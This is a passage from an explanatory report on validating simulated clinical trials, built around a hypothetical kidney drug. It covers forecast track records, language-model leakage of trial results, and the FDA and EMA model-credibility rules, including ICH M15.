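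BioinvestGPT claims that more than 90% of its simulations have been right, a figure that scientists treat with caution, according to *Puls Biznesu*. It has given the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Industri* forecasts for ten more trials at seven Nordic companies. If all ten are right, its record will be 16 out of 17, and the lower end of its confidence interval will be 71%. That would be impressive but wouldn't establish the roughly 97% accuracy that one simulator needs to match a second trial.

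Public forecasts are useful mainly because they prevent companies from publishing only their successes. Suppose 20 start-ups each forecast six trials by tossing a coin. There is a 90% chance that at least one of them gets five or more right, and that company would be the one to publicise its record. BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts before the results, so it could not hide the pelacarsen miss. But nobody knows how many other companies made forecasts that summer and did not disclose them.

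### A close prediction for a known drug

QuantHealth, a company in Tel Aviv, simulates patients' responses using data from ordinary medical care. Beasley says it has published simulations of ulcerative colitis trials and cholesterol drug trials. The cholesterol work probably includes a preprint that Perlman, Goldstein and colleagues posted in August 2026. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) summarises the preprint.

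The preprint is about VESALIUS-CV, a trial of the cholesterol drug evolocumab. The trial randomised 12,257 people with atherosclerosis or diabetes who had not had a heart attack or stroke, according to ACC's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025). The model predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78 (interval 0.70 to 0.87), meaning that major cardiovascular events would happen 22% less often on the drug. In the real trial, 336 patients on evolocumab had such an event, compared with 443 on placebo. *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* reports a hazard ratio of 0.75 (interval 0.65 to 0.86). The ratio was 0.81 for the trial's second main outcome, which included more kinds of event. The prediction is halfway between the two results, so it would have looked accurate against either.

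This is much more informative than a correct "pass", because the model also got the size of the effect about right. According to Yesil Science, the researchers locked the model and ran it before the result was public. But the result came out in November 2025 and the preprint nine months later, and the summary mentions no dated public record of the forecast. The forecast is therefore less well protected against hindsight than the ones Reuters held.

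The prediction was also fairly easy. An earlier trial, FOURIER, had tested evolocumab in 27,564 people with existing cardiovascular disease and found a hazard ratio of 0.80 for almost the same events. Using that number as the prediction would have missed the new result by 0.05, compared with the model's 0.03, and both errors are well within the real trial's margin of error. The model may have done very well at transferring a known effect to healthier patients, but tarvolide has no earlier outcome trial to provide one.

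The researchers also simulated 22 past cardiovascular trials with 24 comparisons between groups. When the model predicted success, it was right 79% of the time, and it predicted 89% of the real successes. The F1 score, a common way to combine these two numbers, was 0.83. A model that always predicted success would have scored the same if 17 of the 24 comparisons had succeeded. Yesil Science doesn't give the number of successes, so the score is hard to interpret.

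The model also predicted well which patients would have an event. That is useful for planning a trial but shows little about the drug, because age and illness mostly determine who has a heart attack.

### A registered simulation that is still waiting for its answer

Mechanistic modellers have put at least one prediction on public record years before the real result. Novartis registered SIRIUS, a simulated trial of the LDL cholesterol-lowering injection inclisiran, on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, as it would a trial with patients. The virtual patients receive doses on day 1, at three months and then every six months, and the listed completion date is 15 December 2023 (Novartis' *In Silico Study Assessing the Impact of Inclisiran*).

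*Predicted efficacy of inclisiran compared to active comparators on cardiovascular outcomes* describes a model built on equations for how atherosclerosis develops. The modellers adjusted it until it reproduced the results of FOURIER and of ORION-10, a trial of inclisiran's effect on cholesterol. They then checked it against trials they had not used for the adjustment, including ODYSSEY OUTCOMES, a large trial of a drug similar to evolocumab. Each virtual patient served as their own control.

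Novartis (2026) expects results in 2027 from ORION-4 and VICTORION-2-PREVENT, two real trials of whether inclisiran prevents heart attacks and strokes. Both compare the drug with placebo, so they can directly test the simulated placebo comparison, but not the simulated comparisons with two other cholesterol drugs, evolocumab and ezetimibe.

SIRIUS has a good chance of being right. Inclisiran lowers the same protein that evolocumab blocks, and many large trials have shown that people with lower LDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. The modellers of both inclisiran and pelacarsen could predict the change in the blood, but pelacarsen's modellers had no earlier trials showing how that change would affect patients' health, because nobody had yet completed an outcome trial of a drug aimed specifically at lipoprotein(a).

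The French cardiology society presents such simulations as a way to help researchers decide what to study next in the years between the early cholesterol results and the proof of benefit (SFC, 2026). It doesn't present them as a replacement for trials.

### How a language model can already know the answer

Researchers can also use an AI model to forecast the results of hundreds of finished trials from their registry records. This gives much larger samples, but the record may reveal the result, or the model may reproduce it from its training data.

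*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) measured both problems. Four large language models estimated how likely each of 675 Phase 3 cancer trials was to be completed. The usual score for such forecasts is the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher chance of completion to a randomly chosen completed trial than to a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On the full records, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.92 and GPT-5.5 0.87.

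Part of this came from the enrolment figure. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who actually joined, so a low figure suggests that the trial stopped early. The typical completed trial had enrolled 102% of its planned number, and the typical stopped trial 47%. Ranking the trials by that percentage alone gave an AUC of 0.755. A conventional machine-learning model, trained on trials that started by 2015, scored 0.72 with the enrolment figure and 0.56 without it.

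The language models lost much less when Fezzi removed the figure, but they often recognised the trial. Given only design details, with no title or registry number, they returned the exact registry number for 43 to 69% of the trials. Testing on trials with recently posted results, as many researchers do to avoid this, doesn't work well because the outcome may have been public long before the posting. Even among trials with results posted from 2025 on, the models identified 36 to 66%.

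Fezzi then tested the models on 136 trials whose final status appeared only after GPT-5.5's training data ended. The scores fell to between 0.57 and 0.72, with Claude scoring highest (interval 0.64 to 0.80). Claude's training data ended later than GPT-5.5's, so it may have seen some of the results, but its lead was largest on trials that neither model could have seen. It therefore probably has some real predictive skill.

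Completing a trial also doesn't show that the drug works, since a trial can run to the end without finding a benefit. Of 434 stopped trials in the wider dataset, lack of efficacy or futility was the stated reason for only 16%, while 28% had trouble enrolling patients. A forecast of completion can help a company plan a trial, but it is almost no help in deciding whether to approve the drug.

Koyun's study, which tested whether simulators use information about the drug itself, found signs of a similar leak. On 245 comparisons from trials newer than Llama 3.1's training data, naming the drug reduced the model's error by 3% when it was given only the protocol, and by 12% when it was given the record as posted. The model could not have memorized these results, so the extra improvement probably came from the wording of the later record. Only 52 comparisons were new to Claude Haiku 4.5, and its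 true error reduction on them could have been anywhere from −26% (an increase in error) to 33%.

*CT Open* (2026) is a public competition with three-month rounds. Each round includes only trials whose first public results appeared during that round. Entrants can use any method, so a company that sells simulations could enter, and it would be hard to accuse it of choosing its own test.

### What accuracy scores leave out

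A model could be right 75% of the time in Fezzi's test by predicting that every trial would complete, because 75% of them did. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ranked the trials better than chance, but it gave most of them a probability of 0 or 100%. Its average squared error was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 from giving every trial a 75% chance of completing.

*Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports a model that was right 87% of the time when it predicted that a Phase 3 trial would succeed. That figure can mislead, because the paper's other figures imply that about 81% of the trials succeeded. The model correctly predicted only 61% of the successes and wrongly predicted success for about 38% of the failures. Its overall accuracy was 61%, so always predicting success would have been more accurate. The likelihood ratio of a predicted success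 is 0.61 / 0.38, or about 1.6, compared with 36 for a positive trial with 90% power.

A forecast of pass or fail also leaves out the size of the effect. Suppose a simulation predicts that tarvolide preserves 6 units of kidney function, when it really preserves 3. The trial will probably succeed and the forecast will count as correct, although the predicted benefit was twice the real one. A forecast can also be wrong when the simulated effect is accurate. If tarvolide preserves only 1.8 units, the 1,000-patient trial is about as likely to fail as to succeed, so even a simulation that used the exact effect would predict the result correctly only about half the time.

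*Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE Phase 3* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the measure litifilimab missed in the TOPAZ trials was SRI-4, a combined score of lupus activity. Biogen says that patients on the drug did somewhat better than those on placebo in both trials, and that placebo patients improved more than those in Phase 2. The antibody may do nothing in systemic lupus, or it may have a small effect that the trials could not separate from a high placebo response. BioinvestGPT's forecast is correct either way. Checking whether its model predicted the drug's effect accurately would require the predicted response rates in both groups.

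### Rebuilding 32 trials from insurance records

Two other projects tested their methods against trials with known results. In the first, published in 2023, Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues used US insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised trials. They selected patients who would have met each trial's entry criteria, compared those who started the drug with those who started the alternative, and adjusted for differences between the groups.

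The correlation between the imitated and real effects was 0.82. The two agreed on statistical significance in 75% of cases, and the imitation's estimate fell within the real trial's confidence interval in 66%. Even two identical trials of the same size would agree by the second measure only 83% of the time, because both are subject to chance.

Agreement depended heavily on how closely the claims data could match the trial. For the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate well, the correlation was 0.93 and 88% of the estimates fell within the interval. For the other 16, the correlation was 0.53 and 50% of the estimates fell within the interval. The researchers divided the trials this way after seeing the results, so the contrast may be somewhat exaggerated. A real difference is still plausible, because claims records often lack measurements that trials use, such as symptom scores or exact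 doses.

These were real patients taking real drugs, so the researchers did not have to predict a biological effect. A simulation of an unapproved drug must also predict that effect, so it is unlikely to do better. Tarvolide's maker could not use this method because it works only for drugs already in ordinary use.

### Why mammograms are easier

The other project is VICTRE, in which FDA scientists simulated a trial comparing digital breast tomosynthesis with ordinary digital mammography. Tomosynthesis combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional picture. According to Carey's *FDA analysis affirms use of computational models in imaging trials*, the scientists generated about 3,000 virtual breasts from a mathematical model of anatomy and simulated the path of X-rays through each one to produce both kinds of image. Mathematical "observers", rather than radiologists, then looked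 for lesions. The results compared well with those of an existing trial in patients, and FDA researchers concluded that simulated imaging trials are a viable source of regulatory evidence for breast-imaging devices.

This simulation of an entire trial, without patients, reached the right answer, but the scientists already knew nearly everything that determined the result. Physicists have measured how fat, glandular tissue and calcium absorb X-rays, and the same laws apply to old and new machines. The manufacturer knows the machine's geometry and detector because it built them. Each image takes seconds, and the breast doesn't react to being imaged. The least certain part was the mathematical observer, because the radiologists it stood in for vary in skill and attention.

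With tarvolide, the effect itself is uncertain. The drug may act on molecules nobody has tested, the kidney may compensate for it over months, and some patients will stop taking it. Researchers know of many of these processes but can't write accurate equations for them. Engineers can also check a simulated breast image the same day by scanning a plastic model of a breast in a real machine, whereas the modellers' prediction for tarvolide covers three years of kidney decline.

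## What validation would a simulated second trial need?

Drug regulators in the United States and the European Union now share a procedure for deciding how thoroughly a company must check a model. It comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies write common guidelines. The ICH started work on it in May 2020 and adopted it as guideline M15 on 29 January 2026, according to *ICH adopts M15 guideline on model-informed drug development* (Eglovitch, 2026). Until then, companies had been unsure which models regulators around the world would accept. The FDA issued M15 as non-binding guidance in June. The guideline took effect in the European Union on 23 July, according to EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026).

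Under M15, a company fills in an assessment table, describing what the model is for and rating how much depends on it. The more that depends on the model, the stricter the checks have to be, but M15 sets no pass mark.

### What goes into the table

The first entry is the question of interest, which the company wants the model to help answer. Tarvolide's maker might ask whether the benefit in its pivotal trial is real or came from luck or a fault in the trial. The second entry is the context of use, the model's exact role in answering that question. Here the company describes the model, the data behind it and any other evidence that bears on the answer.

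The company then rates four things as low, medium or high and justifies each rating. Model influence, the weight given to the model's output, is generally high when the model is the only support. The consequence of a wrong decision is the harm it could cause, such as people taking a drug that doesn't work, and the rating has to reflect both how severe and how likely that harm is. Eglovitch's comparison with the 2024 draft shows that the ICH added most of these instructions on influence and consequence in the final version.

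Model risk combines influence and consequence. It is high when both are high and low when both are low. If they differ, the FDA allows the company to base the rating on the more important of the two, as long as it explains why. Model impact measures how far the company's plan departs from what regulators normally expect. It does not affect the model risk rating, but a high model impact is a good reason to talk to the regulator early.

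Technical criteria are the tests the model has to pass. The company should set them in advance and explain why they are strict enough for the level of risk. Its team then judges whether the model passed and whether the model's output counts as evidence. Regulators can disagree with any of these judgments, including the choice of criteria.

### Verification, validation and applicability

Verification means checking that the code and calculations are correct. The modellers can check the program's output against the earlier equation, which gives a loss of 3 units a year for a typical patient on 100 mg of tarvolide and about 2.7 for someone who clears the drug half as fast. They can also set the drug's effect to zero and run the simulated trial thousands of times. Tarvolide should then beat placebo in about 2.5% of the runs, and a clearly different figure would point to a mistake.

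Validation means comparing the model with data and existing knowledge, while assessing applicability means judging whether the model and its data are adequate for the intended use. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a model predicts almost perfectly how 2,000 past kidney patients declined on ordinary treatment. It would be a good source of prognostic scores, but nobody has yet tested it as a model of tarvolide's effects.

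The FDA also expects modellers to justify their main assumptions, consider alternatives and show how much the results depend on them. For tarvolide, the results depend heavily on how long the drug keeps working, which a six-month Phase 2 trial cannot show. If the effect lasts three years, the drug preserves 3 units and a simulated trial of 1,000 patients succeeds 90% of the time. If it wears off after one year, the drug preserves only 1 unit and the trial succeeds 19% of the time. Modellers who consider both equally likely should report a 54% chance of success, which is weak confirmation.

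Finally, the FDA encourages validation on data the modellers did not use to build the model. M15 does not specify when this is compulsory, but it can be "essential" for some uses, depending partly on model risk.

The ICH experts adapted parts of this scheme from V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models of medical devices. The society had physics-based models in mind. Matching the checks to the risk makes sense for drugs too, but the checks are harder to do. Engineers who rate a model of an artificial heart valve as high-risk can test more valves on a bench. Tarvolide's modellers would need more evidence about what the drug does to patients over three years if they rated their simulation as high-risk, and the obvious source is the trial they want to avoid.

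### Tarvolide's assessment table

Suppose the company considers two plans. In the first, only a simulated trial confirms the pivotal trial. In the second, the company also has strong biomarker data from a separate Phase 2 trial, in which randomised patients on higher doses of tarvolide had larger falls in a marker of kidney scarring. Under this second plan, the company uses the model to estimate whether falls of this size are enough to preserve 3 units of kidney function.

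| Entry | Simulation as the only replication | Simulation beside strong biomarker data |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Is the benefit in the pivotal trial real? | Is the benefit in the pivotal trial real? |
| Context of use | Simulates a second trial with 1,000 virtual patients, using laboratory and Phase 2 data | Converts the measured change in the biomarker into an expected benefit |
| Model influence | High, because nothing else confirms the trial | Low, because the biomarker data carry most of the weight |
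| Consequence of a wrong decision | High, because many people could take a useless drug for years | High, for the same reason |
| Model risk | High | Medium |
| Model impact | High, because regulators would normally expect evidence from patients | Medium, because the model only interprets such evidence |
| Technical criteria | Few false alarms on useless drugs, including drugs with new mechanisms; the same conclusion under every plausible assumption | Accurate predictions of benefit from the biomarker in trials left out of the model |

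The consequence is the same in both columns because the FDA is making the same decision about the same drug, so only the influence differs. The earlier example provides a check on the influence ratings. A drug that had passed one trial had an 80% chance of working, and a positive result from an independent simulator with a likelihood ratio of 4 raised this to 94%. If the simulator is worthless, the chance is still 80%, so one in five drugs approved this way is useless, although the FDA thinks it is one in 17.

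In the second plan, suppose the biomarker data have a likelihood ratio of 6. Those data alone raise the chance that the drug works from 80% to 96%, and the simulator raises it to 99%. If the simulator is worthless, one in 25 approved drugs is useless. That is worse than the one in 100 the FDA would believe, but much less dangerous than one in five.

The "medium" rating for model risk follows an example in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft guidance that applies the same scheme to AI models. In that example, an AI-based camera system checks whether vials of an injectable drug contain the right volume. A mistake could lead to wrong doses, so the consequence is high. But staff also measure a sample from every batch, so the influence is low and the model risk is medium. In a second example, a model's output alone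 determines which trial participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital in case of a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, as in tarvolide's first column.

The pivotal trial is also evidence that the drug works, which could justify Tarvolide's maker in lowering the simulation's influence rating to "medium" in its first plan. But a reviewer would have good reason to insist on "high". The company wants the simulation because the pivotal trial is not enough by itself, and the decision would still depend on what the simulation predicts.

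The FDA may ask for very little documentation for a low-risk AI model, but for a high-risk one it may ask for everything on its list and more, and it expects stricter performance criteria. If the first plan had to match a real trial's false-positive rate of 2.5%, the modellers would need to test it on about 119 ineffective drugs, as calculated earlier. The second plan needs much less validation, because the modellers only have to show that the biomarker predicts benefit.

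M15 covers whether regulators can rely on a model's output. Whether a trial and that output together amount to substantial evidence is a separate legal question, so even a well-completed table would not settle whether tarvolide can be approved. In its June 2026 draft, the FDA expects stronger confirmatory evidence than either plan offers.

### Seven steps for AI models

If tarvolide's simulation includes a machine-learned part, the company could also use the non-binding 2025 draft on AI. The draft sets out seven steps for establishing a model's credibility, meaning justified trust in its performance for a particular use. The company defines the question of interest and the context of use, assesses the model risk, and writes a plan for testing the model. It then carries out the plan, reports the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is good enough for that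 use.

If the model falls short, the company can improve it, test it more rigorously, add safeguards or give up on the proposed use. It can also reduce the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence. Tarvolide's maker would do this by moving from the first column of the table to the second.

The FDA wants companies to describe where the training data came from, how they processed it and why it suits the intended use. The data should be accurate, complete and traceable, and should include enough patients like those the model will be used for. This last requirement is a problem for a simulation of a new drug. In the earlier example, none of the 50,000 past kidney patients took tarvolide.

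Test data have to be independent of the data used to build and adjust the model. They could come from another trial or another health system, for example. If the two datasets overlap, the company has to explain why. The FDA includes likelihood ratios in its examples of suitable performance measures and wants a confidence interval for every estimate. A simulator that correctly classified 16 of 20 effective drugs and 16 of 20 ineffective ones would have an estimated likelihood ratio of 4, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6 to 10.

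The FDA also asks about data drift, which occurs when a model is used on data that differ from its training data. A model used in a drug factory for years needs regular monitoring for drift. A simulated second trial runs only once, so monitoring matters much less, but the training data can already be out of date when it runs. In the earlier example, ordinary kidney care had improved since the training patients were treated, and the model overestimated the loss by 2 units.

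The guidance is still a draft. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the guidances issued between January and 20 October 2026. The FDA has plenty of experience to draw on, since its drug center received over 500 submissions with AI components from 2016 to 2023, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. In July the center added another AI document to its plans, but *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes it as a supplement on the narrower subject of software assurance in manufacturing and clinical investigations.

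Departures may be slowing the work. The FDA's chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, left in 2026, as did its acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, who was the drug center's contact for the draft and has since moved to industry, said it was unclear who now leads the agency's AI efforts (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Following an executive order, the FDA (2026) also now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so companies may have to search for the final version under another name.

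The FDA and the EMA agreed on ten joint principles for AI in drug development on 14 January 2026. The FDA (2026) told its international partners that the principles cover evidence from every phase of a drug's life, and that it expects AI to improve the prediction of efficacy in humans. *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers* (Al-Faruque, 2026) lists a risk-based approach among the main points. That approach is consistent with M15 and the FDA's draft, so a company that followed them would probably not have to change much.

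### A mechanism the model has never seen

A simulation can pass most of these checks and still be wrong about a drug that works in a new way. Suppose modellers have data from trials of several older kidney drugs that all lower the pressure inside the kidney's filters. In those trials, each 10% fall in urinary protein was associated with one unit of preserved kidney function. Tarvolide lowers urinary protein by 30%, so the model predicts a benefit of 3 units.

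The modellers test the model on patients they had set aside from the same trials, and it predicts their results very accurately. But if tarvolide lowers urinary protein by making the kidney reabsorb more of it, without protecting the filters, the drug would have no benefit. Testing the model on more patients from the older trials could not reveal this, because in all of them less protein meant less damage.

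Neither M15 nor the AI draft sets out a test for this step. The most direct test is to leave out one mechanism at a time. Modellers build the model without data on drugs that use that mechanism, predict the results for those drugs, and repeat the process for each mechanism. The sample size is then the number of mechanisms, which is small however many patients took part. If a model predicted correctly for eight out of eight mechanisms, its true failure rate on a new one could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. The modellers would also have to keep their knowledge of the left-out results from influencing the model's design, which is difficult when those results are well known.

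Mechanistic modellers reasonably reply that very few drugs are new in every respect. They can break tarvolide's action into three links: the drug blocks its target, blocking the target reduces scarring, and less scarring preserves kidney function. The company can measure the first two in patients within months. If another kind of drug has already reduced scarring and preserved kidney function, there is evidence for the third link too. This makes the prediction considerably more reliable than one based on urinary protein alone. But all three links must hold, and if each has an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all three do is only 73%. The drug could also cause harm through a route outside the chain. And the last link may be untested, as it was for the heart drug pelacarsen.

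### Locked predictions, blinded challenges and outside reviewers

One safeguard is to lock the simulation before the pivotal trial's results are known. The company would give the FDA the code, the input values and a single main prediction, and could not change them afterwards. The model analysis plan already described in M15 would be a suitable document for this. The FDA recommends that companies write this plan before they access the data or run the analysis, and explain any later changes.

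Locking a simulation before the trial's results are known prevents modellers from adjusting it to match them, but doesn't make its prediction informative. A company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on a pivotal trial will almost always have a model that predicts success, because it would probably have changed the model or dropped the drug if the model had predicted failure. If companies submit favourable simulations for 95% of the drugs that work and 90% of those that don't, the likelihood ratio of a favourable simulation is 0.95 / 0.9, or about 1.06, so it barely changes the odds that the drug works.

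A locked simulation should therefore predict more than success or failure. Tarvolide's trial could test some of these predictions well. With 500 patients on placebo, it would measure their average loss to within about 1.3 units, so it would probably expose a model that predicted 12 units when the true loss was 15. The trial would be much worse at testing predictions about the drug. Suppose half the patients clear tarvolide at the normal rate and half clear it half as fast, and the model predicts a benefit of 3 units for the first half and 4 for the second. The standard error of that 1-unit difference is about 1.9 units, so the trial could not show whether the prediction was right.

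A blinded challenge would test the simulator on many drugs instead of one. An organiser would collect trials with unpublished results, including failures, and give the modellers only the protocols and the evidence available before each trial. The modellers would predict each drug's effect, with a margin of error, and the organiser would score all the predictions at once. The CT Open competition does something similar with trials whose results are about to appear. A challenge for simulated second trials would also need a large share of drugs with new mechanisms and enough failed trials to measure how often the simulator wrongly predicts success.

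The FDA would be in a good position to run such a challenge, because companies send it confidential data on drugs that never reach the market. It generally can't share those data with outsiders, but its staff could run a locked simulator on them and publish only the score. Many of the trials would be old, though, and a language model's training data might include news about what happened to the drugs. Using only future trials would avoid this, but if two new mechanisms for kidney disease reached a Phase 3 result each year, collecting eight would take four years.

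Outside reviewers could look for faults that a score doesn't show. The FDA expects companies to have their data, code and other files ready for regulators to examine, but M15 does not extend this to independent scientists. A company could let a few of them run the simulation in a secure computing environment, change its assumptions and see when the predicted benefit disappears. For a stricter check, the company could give a second team the raw data to build its own model without seeing the first. If their results differed, the result would depend on the modellers' choices. If they agreed, both models might still share an error in the data, such as the faulty creatinine test in the earlier example.

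Companies have commercial reasons to refuse, since their models may be valuable. But accepting a simulation instead of a trial would be a large concession by the FDA, and it seems fair to expect more openness from the company in return. None of these safeguards would prove that the model is right about tarvolide. A good record in blinded challenges would at least give reviewers a measured error rate, which locking and outside review cannot provide.

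### Where a company can raise the idea

Tarvolide's maker would probably start with the FDA's paired meeting programme for model-informed drug development, since it covers both mechanistic and AI models. The company could bring a draft of the assessment table and ask whether the agency agrees with the ratings. It should do this well before the pivotal trial ends, because it can't lock a prediction of the result after that. The programme is small, so the company might have to use an ordinary development meeting instead. The FDA has a separate meeting programme for complex trial designs.

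Qualification is a different route, in which the FDA assesses a tool for a stated use so that companies can apply it to more than one drug. The FDA points developers of AI tools to its qualification programmes and to ISTAND, a pilot for tools that don't fit the older categories. A general model of how kidney disease progresses might be suitable, but a simulation of tarvolide would not be, because most of what matters in it applies only to that drug.

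In April 2026 the FDA proposed a pilot programme for AI in early-phase trials (*AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program*, 2026). Possible uses of AI in the pilot include choosing doses, monitoring safety and deciding whether to continue with a drug. None of these would replace a pivotal trial, but the FDA asked how to measure a model's accuracy and stability, and whether better early decisions lead to fewer late failures. If the pilot recorded each model's predictions and followed the drugs through Phase 3, it could produce some of the track record that simulators lack.

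Companies and academics asked the FDA to clarify the purpose of its AI pilot for early-phase clinical trials and to set specific goals and metrics, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*. The FDA (2026) extended the comment deadline beyond 29 May.

The other proposal is a Quantitative Medicine Innovation Network. Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Innovation in Quantitative Medicine Summit* (2026) describes it as a lasting collaboration between universities, drug companies, the contractors that run trials, regulators and patient advocates. The FDA says its centre for quantitative medicine is setting up the network and also wants more reviewers and companies to use a risk-based credibility framework like the one in M15.

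A network like this could organise blinded challenges, which no single company can do because it has too few failed drugs and too little reason to share them. The agenda for FDA's *Innovation in Quantitative Medicine Summit* (2026), a public meeting on 1 September, included sessions on sharing resources and on what would persuade companies to take part. It did not mention blinded challenges, and the organisers were still asking how the network should be governed.

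## What would regulators outside the United States accept?

Tarvolide's maker will probably want to sell the drug in Europe and Asia too. The European Union has "no formal requirement to include two or more pivotal studies", according to *Points to Consider on Application with 1. Meta-analyses; 2. One Pivotal Study* (2001), by the drug committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA, then abbreviated EMEA). The minimum is generally one controlled trial with "statistically compelling and clinically relevant results".

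### The EMA's conditions for a single trial

The committee still considers it prudent, in most cases, to plan for more than one pivotal trial. Its reasons include an unknown or new mechanism, weak results from the early phases, a field where convincing results have often failed to hold up, and a need to study different patient groups. At least two of these could apply to tarvolide. Its Phase 2 trial lasted only six months, and the company needs to know whether the drug works in patients without diabetes.

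If a company applies with a single pivotal trial, the EMA requires that trial to be "exceptionally compelling" and pays special attention to eight points. A simulation could help with only a few of them.

| What the EMA checks | What it would mean for tarvolide | Could a simulation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | No sign of bias, such as a creatinine test that the drug distorts | No |
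| External validity | Trial patients resemble the people who would take the drug | A little, by predicting how other patients decline |
| Clinical relevance | Preserving 3 units of kidney function matters to patients | Yes, by estimating how much later their kidneys would fail |
| Statistical strength | A result considerably stronger than p < 0.05, with a narrow margin of error | Not directly |
| Data quality | Complete and reliable records | No |
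| Internal consistency | Similar benefits across outcomes and in pre-specified groups | No |
| Centre effects | No single hospital provides most of the patients or the benefit | No |
| Plausibility | The benefit fits what scientists know about the drug and the disease | Yes |

The EMA gives no exact threshold for statistical strength. If it wanted a result as strong as two successful trials, the threshold would be the 0.000625 level used earlier. Even if tarvolide really preserves 3 units, a trial of 1,000 patients would reach that level only about half the time, compared with 91% for a trial of 2,000. The required strength depends partly on how much supportive data the company has, so a simulation the EMA trusted might lower the threshold somewhat.

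In the United States, by contrast, a company can at least offer a simulation as confirmatory evidence. In the EMA's paper, the pivotal trial is itself the confirmatory evidence, and earlier findings only make its result more or less believable. A company whose single trial is merely good can't make up the difference with other evidence.

The company also could not easily pool the real trial with a simulated one. The EMA describes meta-analysis as combining two or more trials, normally randomised and preferably blinded, under a protocol written before anyone knows the results. It also rules out using meta-analysis to reconcile one positive study with one inconclusive one. If modellers had fitted the simulation to the first trial, pooling would count the same patients twice.

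The paper is 25 years old, but no revised version seems to have replaced it, and the EMA still presents it as a scientific guideline on its page *Application with 1. Meta-analyses; 2. One pivotal study*. The agency doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the FDA's 2026 change, and it had little reason to. In Clinical Trials Arena's *FDA to allow one pivotal trial instead of two for drug approval*, GlobalData analyst Sonnika Lamont says the change brings the FDA closer to the EMA and Britain's regulator, which have long accepted a single compelling trial. The FDA is arguably following regulators abroad on the number of trials, although Peter Pitts had wondered whether they would follow the FDA.

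### What the EMA asks of AI models

The EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) covers every model built by machine learning. It would apply to a digital twin, or to the learned part of a tarvolide simulation, but not to a purely mechanistic model. The EMA calls a model "high regulatory impact" if it substantially affects the agency's decisions, for example through the main outcome of a late-stage trial. A simulation offered in place of such a trial would clearly qualify.

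In a pivotal trial, the EMA requires the company to freeze the model and document it in the statistical analysis plan before anyone unblinds the data. The model may not keep learning during the trial, although van der Schaar and colleagues consider a twin's ability to take in new data an advantage over a fixed second trial. If the company makes an unplanned change to the model after opening the dataset, the EMA treats the results as post hoc and unsuitable as confirmatory evidence.

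The EMA also lets modellers use a test dataset only once, and if the model does badly they need a completely new one. It warns that information about the test data can leak into a model indirectly, including through general knowledge of how past studies turned out. This happened when language models recognised old cancer trials from their designs. For high-impact uses, the agency therefore wants a test on data collected after the modellers finished their work, from patients like those the model is meant for.

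A simulated second trial would have trouble meeting this last requirement. Modellers could test its predictions for placebo patients on any new group of people with kidney disease, but to test its predictions for the drug, they would need the patients the company hopes not to recruit.

The EMA prefers transparent models but may accept a black-box model if the company shows that transparent ones perform worse. It may also ask for the full architecture, training data and development logs, unless it has already qualified the model for that use. It expects outside suppliers of high-impact models to have provided these details through the qualification procedure. A start-up that sells simulated trials but keeps its methods secret would therefore be a poor partner for a European application.

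All of this concerns AI used to process or analyse data from real trials. The reflection paper has no section on simulated trials and mentions synthetic data only as a way to enlarge a training set.

The EMA has separate texts for mechanistic models. Its 2018 guideline on PBPK models requires companies to show that their software predicts well for the intended use, and to provide more evidence when that use matters more to the decision. In 2025 the agency proposed a broader guideline on how companies should assess and report mechanistic models, including QSP models. This guideline could eventually cover much of a tarvolide simulation. M15 already applies in the EU.

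More guidance on AI is likely. The EMA's work plan on AI runs until 2028, according to the *Position on the use of artificial intelligence in the medicinal product lifecycle* from EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation. The agency is still working out what it needs to study. *EMA researchers share regulatory research priorities for AI across the lifecycle* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a preprint in which EMA researchers surveyed 273 regulators, industry professionals, patients, academics and health workers about research priorities.

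### The liver-biopsy tool that the EMA accepted

A company with a new method can first discuss it informally with the EMA's Innovation Task Force. It can then ask for qualification advice on how to develop and test the method. Finally, it can ask for a qualification opinion, in which the EMA's drug committee accepts the method for a stated use. The EMA consults the public before it adopts an opinion.

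In 2025 the agency issued what it calls its first such opinion on an AI-based method. Its 2022 opinion on prognostic covariate adjustment was about a statistical procedure. The new opinion covers AIM-NASH, software from the company PathAI for trials in metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring.

To see whether a MASH drug works, doctors take liver biopsies before and after treatment. Pathologists score the tissue for fat, inflammation, swollen cells and scarring. They often disagree, especially about inflammation and swollen cells, so trials commonly use two expert readers and a third to settle disputes. With AIM-NASH, software generates the scores and a single pathologist accepts or rejects each one.

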